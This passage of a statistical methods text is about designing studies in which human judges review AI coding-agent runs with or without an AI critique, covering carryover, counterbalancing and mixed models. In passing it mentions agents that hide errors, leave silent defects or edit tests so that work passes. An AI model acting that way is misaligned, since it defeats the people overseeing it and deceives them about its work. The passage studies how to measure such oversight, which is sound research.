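Same-sitting reading suits an organisation that wants its reviewers to read each run and commit to a verdict before they see a critique. With a second-look control, the study can measure how many more verdicts the critique would correct and how many it would change from right to wrong. It can also show whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra time.

The design can't show whether reviewers should have the critique from the start. Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest that people use the same AI output differently when they see it earlier. Radiologists who saw it earlier found it useful for 36% of the X-rays, compared with 17% for those who saw it later, though this difference could be due to chance.

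This design also cannot measure any reading time that a critique saves, because the judge has already read the log when the critique arrives. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that AI marks added 78 seconds per scan when shown after a first reading and saved 11 seconds when shown from the start. Neither estimate differs reliably from zero. The effect could be much larger with a 90-minute log, where a critique that names step 31 might save the judge an hour, or lead them to skip the part of the log with a defect that the critique missed. To measure this effect, a researcher needs a group of judges who receive the log and the critique together.

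## What carries over between conditions even when no episode repeats?

Judges change over the course of a study even if they never see the same run twice. Suppose a judge in the 40-run study reads twenty runs with the critique, which repeatedly points out where the agent's code hides an error instead of reporting it. When the judge moves on to twenty new runs with only the raw log, they will probably look for hidden errors first. Split assignment does not prevent this, because the judge can apply the habit to any run.

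*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024), a review of experiments in which people try two techniques one after the other, lists this kind of carryover separately from learning and exhaustion. Practice improves judging and tiredness worsens it in either condition, but these period effects cancel if half the judges start with each condition. Varying the order doesn't cancel the habit of looking for hidden errors, because that habit comes only from the critique and raises the raw-log scores only of judges who had the critique first.

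Carryover can also lower later scores. A judge who has relied on the critique for twenty runs may stop reading logs closely, and then do worse without it than if they had never had it. Judges also form an impression of how often the agent fails. If the critique exposes more defects than unaided reading does, judges who start with it may come to expect defects and reject more raw-log runs, both defective and sound, so their overall accuracy might barely change.

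Judges' opinions of the assistant also carry over. A judge who has seen a few false alarms may ignore a later critique that is right. Judges who have worked under both conditions can also guess that the study is about the critique. Some will put extra effort into using it, while others may want to show that they never needed it.

### How much judges change during a study

Some radiology studies have measured change within a single session. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six reading studies and combined them into five datasets. In the four datasets with timings, the time per case fell by 9% to 23% between the start and end of a session. The table gives the changes over a whole session, with "n.s." for those that were not statistically significant.

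| Session | Time per case | Abnormal cases caught | Normal cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | −16% | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 mammograms | −23% | −7 points (n.s.) | +7 points (n.s.) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −18% | −1 point (n.s.) | +27 points |
| 100 chest X-rays | no data | −8 points | +5 points (n.s.) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −9% | −41 points | +3 points (n.s.) |

Readers improved over the shortest session, but missed more abnormalities as they worked through the two longest. Practice followed by fatigue would explain this pattern, as would readers gradually revising their estimate of how many cases were abnormal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues urge caution, because the six studies were not designed to answer this question and the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Most of the studies also used only a few case orders, so harder cases may have fallen near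 the end.

The drop in detection may not occur in ordinary work. The radiology news article *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?* (AuntMinnie) describes a later screening trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, in which readers were as likely to detect a cancer on the 40th case as on the first, although they recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on.

Changes between sessions can be larger. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* tested a tool that searches for similar scans. In one arm, the tool was optional in both sessions, and the median time per case fell from 159 to 102.5 seconds. In the other arm, radiologists took 166 seconds without the tool and 145 in a later session that required it, a difference that was not significant. If a second session saves about 56 seconds anyway, the tool may have added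 about half a minute per case, though the second arm taken alone suggests it added none.

The nearest evidence for agent oversight comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). They gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the supplied checks missed, and one that visibly failed the checks. The study varied the type of defect rather than the oversight condition, but it shows how much people's judging changed from one round to the next.

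Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They checked beyond the supplied tests on about nine tasks in ten in both rounds, but their checks were better in the second. They produced evidence of the defect on 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised it on 54%, up from 31%. The gains in recognising and fixing defects remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

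The researchers showed participants their first-round results before the second round, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 23-point rise between rounds came from practice. One participant, who had failed a task they thought they had done well on, suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Whatever its cause, the rise is more than twice the ten-point benefit of the critique in the running example.

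Some changes may be much briefer. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a judge's verdict on one run depends partly on whether the previous run visibly failed, even when the condition stays the same.

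### Judges who talk and judges who see the answers

One judge's experience can also influence another's verdicts. Under split assignment, one judge reads run 17 with the critique while another reads it with only the raw log. If the first tells the second that a change at step 31 breaks the handling of failed payments, the second has in effect received the critique. Suppose this happens for a fifth of the raw-log readings, and their accuracy rises by the critique's full 10 points. Overall raw-log accuracy then rises from 70% to 72%, and the critique appears to add 8 points instead of 10. Giving each judge only one condition wouldn't prevent this.

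Shared notes can damage the comparison more than a conversation can, because a tip such as "check whether the agent edited the tests" helps with every later run and reaches everyone who opens the document. Judges who confer also make the same mistakes, so eight of them provide less independent evidence than eight who work alone.

A reference answer is the most direct leak. Judges who see results between rounds learn which of their methods worked, and they can also learn roughly how many runs are defective. If the agent in a coding run was fixing a bug in a public project, the project's own fix may be online, where a judge can find it with one search.

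Most of these leaks are easy to reduce. The researcher can withhold all results until the last verdict is in, ask judges not to discuss the runs, block or record web searches, and ask everyone at the end what they heard from others. People who share an office will still talk, so it may be better to give a whole team the same condition at the same time, as in trials where entire hospitals switch treatments together. This makes the comparison less precise, because differences between four teams are harder to average out than differences between twenty separate judges.

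### What the usual comparison estimates

Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, sets out the standard model for a study with two conditions and two periods. Here a period is a block of runs that a judge reads under one condition. Each score is the sum of an overall average μ, a period effect π, the direct effect τ of the current condition, any carryover λ from the previous condition, the judge's own level, and chance. Half the judges take the conditions in each order, so the expected scores are:

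| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | μ + π₁ + τ_A | μ + π₂ + τ_B + λ_A |
| B, then A | μ + π₁ + τ_B | μ + π₂ + τ_A + λ_B |

The usual analysis subtracts each judge's score under A from their score under B. The expected results are

A first: (τ_B − τ_A) + (π₂ − π₁) + λ_A

B first: (τ_B − τ_A) − (π₂ − π₁) − λ_B

and their average is

(τ_B − τ_A) − ½(λ_B − λ_A).

The period effects have cancelled. If both groups read the same runs in each period, any difference in difficulty between the two sets of runs is part of π and cancels as well. Half the difference in carryover remains. (The formula is the same with the letters swapped, so the estimate of A minus B is the true difference minus half of λ_A − λ_B.)

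Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with the raw log, the critique adds 10 percentage points, and practice adds 5 points in the second period. Suppose also that judges who start with the critique learn something that adds 6 points when they later judge without it, while judges who start with the raw log learn nothing beyond ordinary practice.

| Order | First period | Second period | Critique minus raw log |
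|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log, then critique | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Critique, then raw log | 80% | 81% | −1 point |

The average of 15 and −1 is 7, so the study reports 7 points instead of 10. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the medical equivalent, in which leftover drug makes a placebo look effective. *Disadvantages*, a page of Penn State's online course notes, explains that the bias arises only when the two carryovers differ. If judges also learned something worth 6 points from the raw log, the two carryovers would cancel and the study would correctly report 10.

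Negative carryover is more dangerous. If relying on the critique made judges 6 points worse without it, the study would report a benefit of 13 points. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) shows that positive carryover makes a real benefit harder to detect but does not raise the risk of declaring a benefit that isn't there. Negative carryover does raise that risk. A critique that doesn't help judges but makes them careless would look helpful, because it would lower the raw-log scores it is compared with.

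The four averages in the table can't show whether carryover occurred. The critique's advantage is 10 points in the first period (80% against 70%) and 4 in the second (85% against 81%). Carryover of 6 points would produce this pattern. So would a critique that adds 10 points for new judges and 4 for practised ones. The pattern could also arise if the critique always adds 7 points but the judges who had it first happen to be 3 points better than the others. Koner explains that four averages allow only three comparisons. Two are needed to estimate the effects of period and condition, which leaves only one for all the other explanations.

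### Testing for carryover first

In 1965 the statistician Grizzle proposed testing for carryover before choosing which periods to analyse, a method that became known as the two-stage procedure. The researcher first adds up each judge's two scores. Both groups have worked under both conditions and in both periods, so without carryover their average totals should be equal. In the example they are 155 and 161, and the difference of 6 is the carryover. If the difference is not statistically significant, the researcher analyses both periods as usual. If it is, the researcher discards the second period, where the carryover occurred, and compares the two groups in the first.

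The first problem is that the test lacks power. Subtracting one of a judge's two scores from the other removes the judge's general ability, whereas adding the scores counts it twice. If there are *n* judges in each order, and the variance is σ_b² between judges and σ_w² between scores from the same judge, the model gives the following variances.

| Estimate | Variance | Standard error relative to the usual estimate, if a judge's two scores correlate at 0.7 |
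|---|---|---|
| Effect of the condition, both periods | σ_w²/*n* | 1 |
| Effect of the condition, first period only | 2(σ_b² + σ_w²)/*n* | 2.6 |
| Carryover | 4(2σ_b² + σ_w²)/*n* | 4.8 |

Grizzle recommended a lenient 10% threshold for the carryover test because of this weakness. Even at that threshold and with the correlation in the table, the test has an 80% chance of detecting carryover only when the resulting bias is about six times the standard error of the usual estimate. A non-significant result is therefore very poor evidence that carryover has not biased the usual estimate.

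In 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman showed that the two-stage procedure as a whole has a false-positive rate above the nominal 5% even when there is no carryover, and that the rate increases further when there is some. Senn illustrates this in *Testing Times* with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment effect and no carryover. The usual analysis was significant in 50 trials and the first-period analysis in 53, both close to the expected 5%, but the two-stage procedure was significant in 91.

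Nearly all the excess came from the 99 trials that failed the carryover test, about as many as a 10% threshold should produce by chance. The first-period comparison was significant in 48 of them, so a researcher whose trial failed the test would have had almost an even chance of reporting an effect that did not exist.

This happens because a chance difference in skill between the groups affects both tests. Suppose the group that starts with the critique happens to get the better judges. Its totals are higher, which looks like carryover, so the researcher analyzes only the first period. But in that period the better judges have the critique and the worse ones have the raw log, so the difference in skill looks like a benefit of the critique. The usual analysis avoids this problem because it compares each judge with themselves. Under the third explanation of the example above, the usual estimate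 of 7 points is correct and the first-period estimate of 10 is too high.

Senn also proposed a correction for people who still want to use the procedure. It multiplies the two thresholds, so a first-period comparison that follows a failed carryover test must be significant at 0.5% instead of 5%. This restores the error rate, but few small studies could meet the stricter threshold.

Researchers have continued to use the procedure despite the criticism. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a study of a dementia drug, tested each outcome for carryover, found it for a test of simple calculation, and analysed only the first period for that outcome. In *Viewpoint*, Senn (2022) was still urging statisticians to give the procedure up.

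Senn instead recommends dealing with carryover before the trial starts. In *The AB/BA crossover*, Senn (1994) argues that every analysis of an AB/BA trial depends on some assumption about carryover, so researchers should base that assumption on knowledge of the treatment and make it true with a long enough washout. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn calls adequate washout the only defence.

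### Why waiting removes a drug but not a skill

Researchers can measure how quickly a drug leaves the body. Penn State gives five half-lives as an example of a suitable washout, after which about 3% of the drug remains. Nobody has measured how quickly reviewers forget where coding agents hide their errors, and a good reviewer would want to keep that knowledge. Penn State's example of permanent carryover is an educational test that teaches people something during the first period.

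Habits can have the same effect in medicine. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV-prevention trial in which young women used a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill in random order. The ring needs no attention once it is in place, so women who started with it may have found a daily pill especially burdensome and taken it less regularly than they otherwise would have. A longer gap between the two would clear the first drug from the body but might not make the pill feel less burdensome. A judge who goes back to raw logs after twenty runs with a critique may similarly find the work tedious.

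Breaks still help with effects that fade. A night's rest should deal with most fatigue, and if Dissanayake and colleagues' result is right, the extra alertness that follows an obvious failure may not outlast the next successful run. But a break also gives judges more time to compare notes. Senn's principle that decisions about carryover should rest on knowledge of the treatment applies to oversight as well as to drugs. Here, we know that judges learn, which is a reason not to rely on washout.

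### Three ways to limit the damage

Training judges until they stop improving reduces practice effects during the study. *The learning curve in bladder MRI using VI-RADS assessment score* followed three readers through five batches of scans. Their average time per scan fell from 5.2 to 3.9 minutes over the first three batches, then levelled off at about 3.5. But the readers differed a lot. One stayed close to 4 minutes throughout, while another went from 6.3 minutes to 3.0 and was still getting faster in the fourth batch. A fixed amount of training would therefore be too much for some judges and too little for others. Training on long logs also takes a lot of time, since ten 90-minute runs add up to 15 hours per judge. Judges may also keep getting more accurate after their speed levels off.

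If critiques teach judges things that raw logs don't, training judges on raw logs before the study will not remove differential carryover. Training them on critiques might, because every judge would then have learned those things before the study began. But the raw-log condition would then show how people judge without a critique after having learned from critiques. That comparison suits a company whose reviewers already use critiques and that is considering dropping them, but it would probably understate the benefit for a company deciding whether to introduce them.

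A second option is to have everyone use the raw log first, so that no raw-log verdict can benefit from an earlier critique. In the example, every judge would go from 70% to 85%, and the critique would appear to add 15 points, although 5 of them would be due to practice. A control group that reads raw logs in both periods would make it possible to measure the practice effect, but if the groups are the same size, only a quarter of the verdicts come from people using the critique.

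The third option is to give each judge a single condition. Judges still practise and tire, but about equally in both groups, and no one brings habits from one condition to the other. Every run still gets a verdict under each condition, so differences in difficulty cancel. However, differences between judges no longer cancel, which seriously reduces precision when there are few judges. Giving all judges a short test on the same raw logs beforehand can recover some of that precision. Shi and Ye show that properly adjusting for baseline measurements does not reduce precision in large samples and may improve it. The test adds reading time, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts later scores.

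### What remains if only the first period counts

Discarding the second period of a crossover drug trial leaves two groups of different patients, as in an ordinary trial without crossover. An oversight study with split assignment can still compare verdicts on the same episodes. Suppose eight judges read ten runs each. In the first period, four judges split runs 1 to 20 evenly and read them with the raw log, while the other four split the same runs evenly and read them with the critique. In the second period, the groups switch conditions and read runs 21 to 40. If the researcher discards the second period, the remaining data cover only one condition per judge, but they still include a verdict under both conditions for each of the first 20 runs. The comparison is therefore still paired by episode, though no longer by judge.

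This works only if both groups read the same runs in the same period. If one group started with runs 1 to 20 and the other with runs 21 to 40, a researcher using the first period alone would be comparing different runs. The researcher therefore has to set the order before the study begins.

The table shows what is lost with each choice, using the six variances from the earlier example, where verdicts are marked out of 20 and the critique adds one mark. Every study in the table starts with 80 verdicts, and the first-period analyses use 40 of them.

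| Analysis | Standard error, 8 judges with 10 runs each | Standard error, 40 judges with 2 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| One condition per judge throughout | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| First period only, same 20 runs under both conditions | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| First period only, different runs under each condition | 1.17 | 0.94 |

With eight judges, the first-period analysis doubles the standard error, mostly because each condition has only four judges. Keeping the same runs helps a little. With 40 judges, individual differences average out better, so the standard error increases less and pairing by episode matters more.

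Avoiding carryover can therefore do more harm than the carryover itself. *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) concludes that in many situations, carryover would have to be substantial to make separate groups preferable, and that this much carryover is unlikely. According to a formula that Koner quotes, using both periods gives more power as long as the carryover, as a fraction of the true effect, is below 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between a judge's two scores. In the example of 6 points of carryover and a 10-point effect, the fraction is 0.6, so using both periods gives more power for any correlation above 0.02.

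Power concerns only whether the study detects a benefit. A company deciding whether a critique is worth an extra ten minutes per run also needs to know how large the benefit is, since 7 points may lead to a different decision from 10. One way to weigh bias against variance is to add the square of the bias to the variance. With the variances in the table and eight judges, using both periods gives the smaller total unless the difference in carryover exceeds 1.7 marks, which is more than the critique itself adds. With 40 judges, the limit falls to 1.1 marks. This calculation applies to a single study. Over many studies, chance errors average out but the bias remains, so a field that always used both periods could become very confident of the wrong figure.

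Researchers have to choose the main analysis before they collect the data, because choosing it afterwards based on a carryover test would bring back the two-stage procedure. They can still use the other analysis as a check, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Researchers who can recruit many judges can also give each judge only a few runs. A judge who has read a single run with a critique has had little chance to learn a habit from it, and with many judges the first-period check is precise enough to be useful.

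## How should judges, episodes and order be counterbalanced?

A researcher planning a paired study has to decide which judge reads which runs, under which condition and in what order. *Counterbalancing* means making these assignments so that each condition is used equally often with each set of runs and in each position in the sequence. Easy runs, practice and fatigue then affect all the conditions alike.

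### Two conditions and two sets of runs

Suppose the researcher splits the 40 runs into two sets, X and Y. Each judge reads one set with the raw log (condition A) and the other with the log and critique (condition B), which can be scheduled in four ways. In the invented scores below, judges are right 70% of the time on average with the raw log, the critique adds 10 points, practice adds 5 points in the second block, and set X is 6 points easier than set Y.

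| Group | First block | Second block | Critique minus raw log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, raw log: 73% | Y, critique: 82% | 9 points |
| 2 | Y, raw log: 67% | X, critique: 88% | 21 points |
| 3 | X, critique: 83% | Y, raw log: 72% | 11 points |
| 4 | Y, critique: 77% | X, raw log: 78% | −1 point |

Each set appears under each condition once in the first block and once in the second. The average of the four groups equals the true gain of 10 points, although no single group's result does. If every judge had used the raw log first (groups 1 and 2), the estimated gain would have been 15 points. If set X had always come with the raw log (groups 1 and 4), it would have been 4.

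Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016) describe this scheme in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*. Groups 1 and 3 alone would also average 10 points, but set X would then always come first. If the critique seemed to help less in the second block, experimenters couldn't tell whether this was due to the block's position or the runs in set Y. Vegas and colleagues accepted this ambiguity in their own experiment, where 22 students tested one program in the first session and another a week later, because students could have told each other about the faults if both programs had been used in both sessions.

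Eight judges read ten runs each, with two judges in each of the four groups. Set X is runs 1 to 20 and set Y is runs 21 to 40.

| Raw log first | Critique first | First five runs | Last five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Judge 5 | 1–5 | 31–35 |
| Judge 2 | Judge 6 | 6–10 | 36–40 |
| Judge 3 | Judge 7 | 21–25 | 11–15 |
| Judge 4 | Judge 8 | 26–30 | 16–20 |

The two judges in a row read the same runs in the same order, with the conditions reversed. Every run gets one verdict under each condition, for a total of 80 verdicts. Both verdicts on a run come from the same block, so the effects of practice cancel within each run. The first block alone covers 20 runs under both conditions, as the first-period check described earlier requires. The researcher should assign people to the eight places at random. One drawback is that each run appears in only one block. Reading every run in both blocks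 under both conditions would take 160 verdicts.

The sets of runs don't have to be equally difficult, but it helps if they are. A difference in difficulty makes individual judges' results vary more, and it no longer cancels out if the groups end up unequal. To balance the sets, the researcher can sort the runs by task, length and whether they contain a defect, then split each category between the sets at random.

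Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, protected their comparison from uneven sets in another way. They randomly divided 20 brain scans into two sets, one with four scans on which the AI had raised a false alarm and the other with six. Nine radiologists read one set with AI and the other without, then swapped the conditions at least four weeks later. Because each radiologist read both sets in both conditions and used both conditions in each session, the difference between the sets and any general improvement between sessions cancel for every reader, so the number of readers doesn't have to be even. The drawback is that everyone reads every scan twice and may remember it from the first session.

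### Four conditions

Suppose the researcher adds condition C, a list of evidence extracted from the log, and condition D, the code changes alone. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put each condition in each position once. Researchers usually choose them with a *Latin square*, a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column. Here the rows are judges and the columns are blocks. In the simplest square, each row shifts the letters one place to the left: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

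In this square, the critique (B) comes immediately before C in three of the four rows and never immediately before A or D. If judges learn something from the critique that adds 6 points in the next block, C's average will be 4.5 points too high.

A *Williams design* is a Latin square, or a pair of them, in which each condition also follows each other condition equally often. It is named after the statistician E. J. Williams, who published the method in 1949. One version for four conditions is:

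| Judge | Order | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B D C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B C A D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C D B A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D A C B | DA, AC, CB |

Four conditions form twelve ordered pairs, and each appears exactly once. The 6-point learning effect from the critique now reaches each of the other three conditions once, raising each by 1.5 points on average, so comparisons among those three are fair again. But the critique still appears to add 8.5 points over the raw log instead of 10.

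The runs need to rotate as well. The researcher can divide them into four sets and have each judge read a different set under each condition. Combining the four orders above with four rotations of the sets gives 16 schedules, in which each set appears under each condition in each position exactly once. No arrangement of the sets achieves this with only the four orders. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha offer an algorithm that constructs designs for studies with more factors to balance, with two to five levels per factor.

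### Why three conditions need six orders

Three conditions need all six orders to balance both position and neighbouring pairs. Three orders contain six neighbouring pairs, which matches the number of ordered pairs, but they can't include every pair if each condition must also appear once in each position. If one judge has ABC, the judge who starts with B must have BCA, because BAC would put C last twice. The remaining judge must then have CAB. The pairs AB, BC and CA occur twice each in these orders, and BA, CB and AC never occur. The mirror-image orders (ACB, CBA, BAC) supply the missing pairs.

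*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) gives designs with as many orders as conditions when the number of conditions is even, and twice as many when it is odd. Five conditions therefore need ten orders, and the number of judges should be a multiple of ten.

A contributor to *Williams design 3-way*, a forum discussion about drug trials, argues that a simple Latin square would do as well as a design with the extra orders, because it balances the periods and the usual analysis leaves carryover out. That argument is less reasonable for judges, who keep what they have learned, than for a drug that has left the body before the next period.

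### When a judge has time for only some conditions

If each judge can manage only two of the four conditions, the researcher can give different judges different pairs. There are six pairs, each with two possible orders, so twelve judges cover them all. Each condition then gets six judges, three who take it first and three who take it second. The package described in R Project's *crossdes-package* (2013) constructs such designs and checks their balance.

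Only two of the twelve judges compare the critique directly with the raw log. Others contribute indirectly, for example when one judge compares the critique with the code changes alone and another compares the raw log with the code changes alone. For the same number of verdicts, comparisons within judges provide two-thirds as much information as they would if every judge worked under all four conditions. With three conditions per judge, the figure rises to eight-ninths, but a fully balanced design needs 24 judges. If the researcher mainly wants to compare the critique with the raw log, it is better to assign that pair to more judges than to assign every pair equally often.

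### Blocks or a mixture?

A judge can work in blocks, finishing all the runs under one condition before starting the next (as in the tables above), or switch conditions from run to run. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists worked in blocks in Design 1, while the participants in *HANSEL* switched after every run.

Mixing the conditions spreads practice more evenly between them than running each in a block. Suppose a judge improves by one point with each of ten runs. In two blocks of five, whichever condition comes second gets a 5-point advantage. Alternating the conditions reduces this to 1 point, and the order ABBAABBAAB reduces it to 0.2. The advantage cancels in the average over judges if half of them have the reverse order, but a smaller advantage makes individual results less noisy and biases the average less if a judge drops out.

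However, mixing lets what judges learn from critiques affect more of their raw-log verdicts. Suppose a single critique teaches a judge something that permanently adds 6 points to later raw-log verdicts. If judges work in blocks, the measured gain is 7 points instead of 10, as in the earlier example. If they alternate, with half starting on each condition, nine in ten raw-log verdicts come after at least one critique, and the measured gain is 4.6 points. The bias would be smaller if the lesson took many critiques to learn. Mixing also leaves no useful first period to analyze separately, because only each judge's first run is free of earlier influence.

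Switching between conditions also makes judging harder. Judges have to remember which tools they have, and someone who has just read three critiques may expect a raw log to have its errors marked too. These problems matter most for short tasks. With a 90-minute log, a minute spent adjusting to another display is trivial, so the better reason for using blocks is to limit carryover. Blocks also resemble ordinary work more closely, since a reviewer will usually have either a critique for every run or none at all. Mixing is more attractive when the conditions are two layouts of the same information, there is little to learn from either, and the judges have already practised with both.

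### What counterbalancing cannot remove

Counterbalancing cancels effects that are the same in every condition, but the Williams design only reduces differential carryover, and only if the carryover lasts for just one block. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that researchers usually consider only the immediately preceding treatment, because effects from earlier ones are usually negligible if that one's is. But a skill may not fade this way. In the four-condition design above, each of the other three conditions comes after the critique in two of the four orders. If the lesson is permanent, it raises all three by 3 points, and the critique appears to add 7 points, just as in the two-condition study.

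Some designs cancel the effect of one block on the next, provided that effect is the same under both conditions. Penn State gives one for two conditions and four blocks, with the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Each condition follows itself as often as it follows the other, so a 6-point effect on whatever comes next would raise both averages equally. But a judge who has learned from critiques to look for hidden errors may gain nothing from the habit when a critique already points them out. If the habit helps only with the raw log, the measured benefit of critiques falls from 10 points to 7.75 when the effect lasts one block and to 6.25 when it is permanent.

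The researcher can instead measure carryover by adding judges who stay with one condition throughout, like the control arm for repeat reading. One of the experiments that Vegas and colleagues describe included such groups. But this estimate comes from comparing different judges, so it is imprecise when there are few of them.

### A model with judges and episodes

The analysis has to follow the design. For marks on a scale, a suitable *mixed model* is:

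score = average + period + condition + judge + judge × condition + episode + episode × condition + residual

Period and condition are *fixed effects*, meaning that the model estimates a specific value for each, such as 5 points for the second block. Judges and episodes are *random effects*, meaning that the model estimates only how widely they vary, both in general and in their response to the condition. If the conditions change from episode to episode, the model can use each episode's position in the sequence instead of its block.

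The judge × condition and episode × condition terms are easy to leave out, but Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring a source of random variation can seriously bias the test of a condition. If eight judges each read all 40 runs, 20 under each condition, the six variances from the earlier example give a correct standard error of 0.35 marks. A model that allows judges and runs to differ only in their general level would give about 0.2, and a critique with no effect would then test as significant about a quarter of the time.

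With only one verdict per run under each condition, the model cannot separate the episode × condition term from the residual. The standard error remains valid because the residual includes that variation. The judge × condition term still matters, but eight judges are too few to estimate it well.

Right-or-wrong verdicts need a logistic model, which predicts the odds of a correct verdict. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used one with a random effect for each item, then checked whether the results held when the effect of the condition could vary. Logistic models express the difference between conditions as an odds ratio. To convert it to percentage points, the researcher has to calculate the predicted accuracy under each condition and subtract.

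Software researchers have been slow to adopt these methods. In a 2024 review, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas examined 67 experiments from papers that cited Vegas and colleagues' guide. The experimenters had properly addressed only 29.5% of the threats to validity that the guide lists, and had modelled carryover in only two experiments. Some argued that the crossover design had already dealt with the threats. Frattini and colleagues reply that counterbalancing separates order effects from the treatment effect but doesn't remove them from the data, so the analysis still has to account for them.

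### Why a plain paired t-test can go wrong

A plain paired t-test subtracts each judge's score with the raw log from their score with the critique, then averages these differences over all the judges. Suppose the critique adds 10 points, practice adds 5 points in the second block, and the runs are equally difficult. The difference is then 15 points for judges who start with the raw log and 5 for those who start with the critique. With four judges in each order, the average is 10, which is correct. With five starting with the raw log and three with the critique, it is (5 × 15 + 3 × 5)/8 = 11.25. In general, the error is the period effect (here, the 5 points from practice) multiplied by the difference in group sizes and divided by the total number of judges.

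The remedy is to average within each order and then take the midpoint of the two averages, which gives 10 again. A mixed model with a period term makes an equivalent adjustment. The adjustment is useful even when the groups are equal, because a period effect still affects the variance of the estimate, though it does not bias it (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019, *CONSORT 2010 statement*). In this example, the t-test would count the gap between 15 and 5 as random disagreement among judges, which makes the result look less certain than it is.

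Vegas and colleagues' experiment shows both problems. Students found 55.3% of the faults with tests based on the program's code and 47.0% with tests based on its specification. The published statistics imply that 12 students used the methods in one order and 10 in the other, and that scores differed by about 7.6 points between the two sessions. Adjusting for the session difference widens the gap between the methods from 8.3 to 9.0 points. A plain paired t-test would give a p-value of about 0.07, while the mixed model gives 0.041.

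Vegas and colleagues compare the mixed model with a Wilcoxon test, which gave p = 0.133, and conclude that the wrong analysis makes the two methods look equally effective. But the results of the two analyses differ partly because the Wilcoxon test uses ranks and the mixed model uses scores. A p-value of 0.133 is also poor evidence that the two methods are equally effective.

A small imbalance between orders hardly matters in a larger study. In *Cross-over trials*, Bland analyses a trial of a homeopathic remedy for mental fatigue in which two of the 86 volunteers did not return, leaving 43 in one order and 41 in the other. Scores rose by about 1.9 points in the second period, but adjusting for this changed the estimated effect only from 1.04 to 1.08. Bland still recommends the adjustment because it has no drawback.

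### Missing verdicts

Dropouts can unbalance a schedule. If group 4 drops out of the first table, the remaining three groups average 13.7 points instead of 10. A model with terms for period and set can still recover the 10, because groups 1 and 3 balance each other. Group 2 no longer has a counterpart, so it contributes only to the estimates of the other effects.

Deleting incomplete pairs can create a new imbalance. If judge 1 in the schedule above leaves halfway, runs 31 to 35 have no verdict with the critique. Dropping those runs leaves judge 1 with only raw-log verdicts and judge 5 with only critique verdicts, so the difference in their ability no longer cancels out. Dwan and colleagues generally prefer a mixed model that uses all the available data. That approach is valid if the data are *missing at random*, which roughly means that whether a verdict is missing depends only on information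 the researcher has.

Why verdicts are missing matters more than how many are missing. Suppose judges using the raw log abandon a quarter of the hard runs, while judges with the critique finish every run. The raw-log judges would then be right on 73% of the runs they complete instead of 70%, and the critique's gain would shrink from 10 points to 7. A model with episode terms can largely correct this, because other verdicts show that the abandoned runs were hard. It can't correct for judges who abandon exactly the runs they were about to get wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by requiring a verdict on every run, even a guess, or by counting "could not decide" as a separate outcome. A substitute judge can supply any missing verdicts.

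### A permutation test

A *permutation test*, such as the sign-flipping test described earlier for AgentGUI, needs fewer assumptions than a mixed model. If the condition changed nobody's verdict on any run, judges 1 and 5 would have given the same verdicts had they swapped conditions. The researcher therefore recalculates the critique's apparent gain for every assignment the original randomisation could have produced, and finds the proportion of these gains that are at least as large as the observed one.

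The reshuffling has to match what the researcher randomised. In the eight-judge schedule, judges 1 and 5 can exchange conditions because they read the same runs in the same order, but judges 1 and 7 can't, because they read different runs and nobody knows what verdict judge 1 would have given on run 21. If a coin toss in each of the four rows decided who began with the raw log, there were 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/16, or 0.125, so the result could not be significant at the 5% level. With twelve judges in six rows, the minimum would be 0.031.

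Shuffling the labels "raw log" and "critique" freely among all 80 verdicts would produce much smaller but misleading p-values. The judges received their conditions in blocks of five runs, so a judge who tires badly in the second block affects five verdicts at once.

The permutation test also treats the runs as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold for new ones. And a significant result could come entirely from carryover, for example if a useless critique made judges careless afterwards. A sensible plan is to use the mixed model for the estimate and its margin of error, and the permutation test to check that the result doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.

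### What to report

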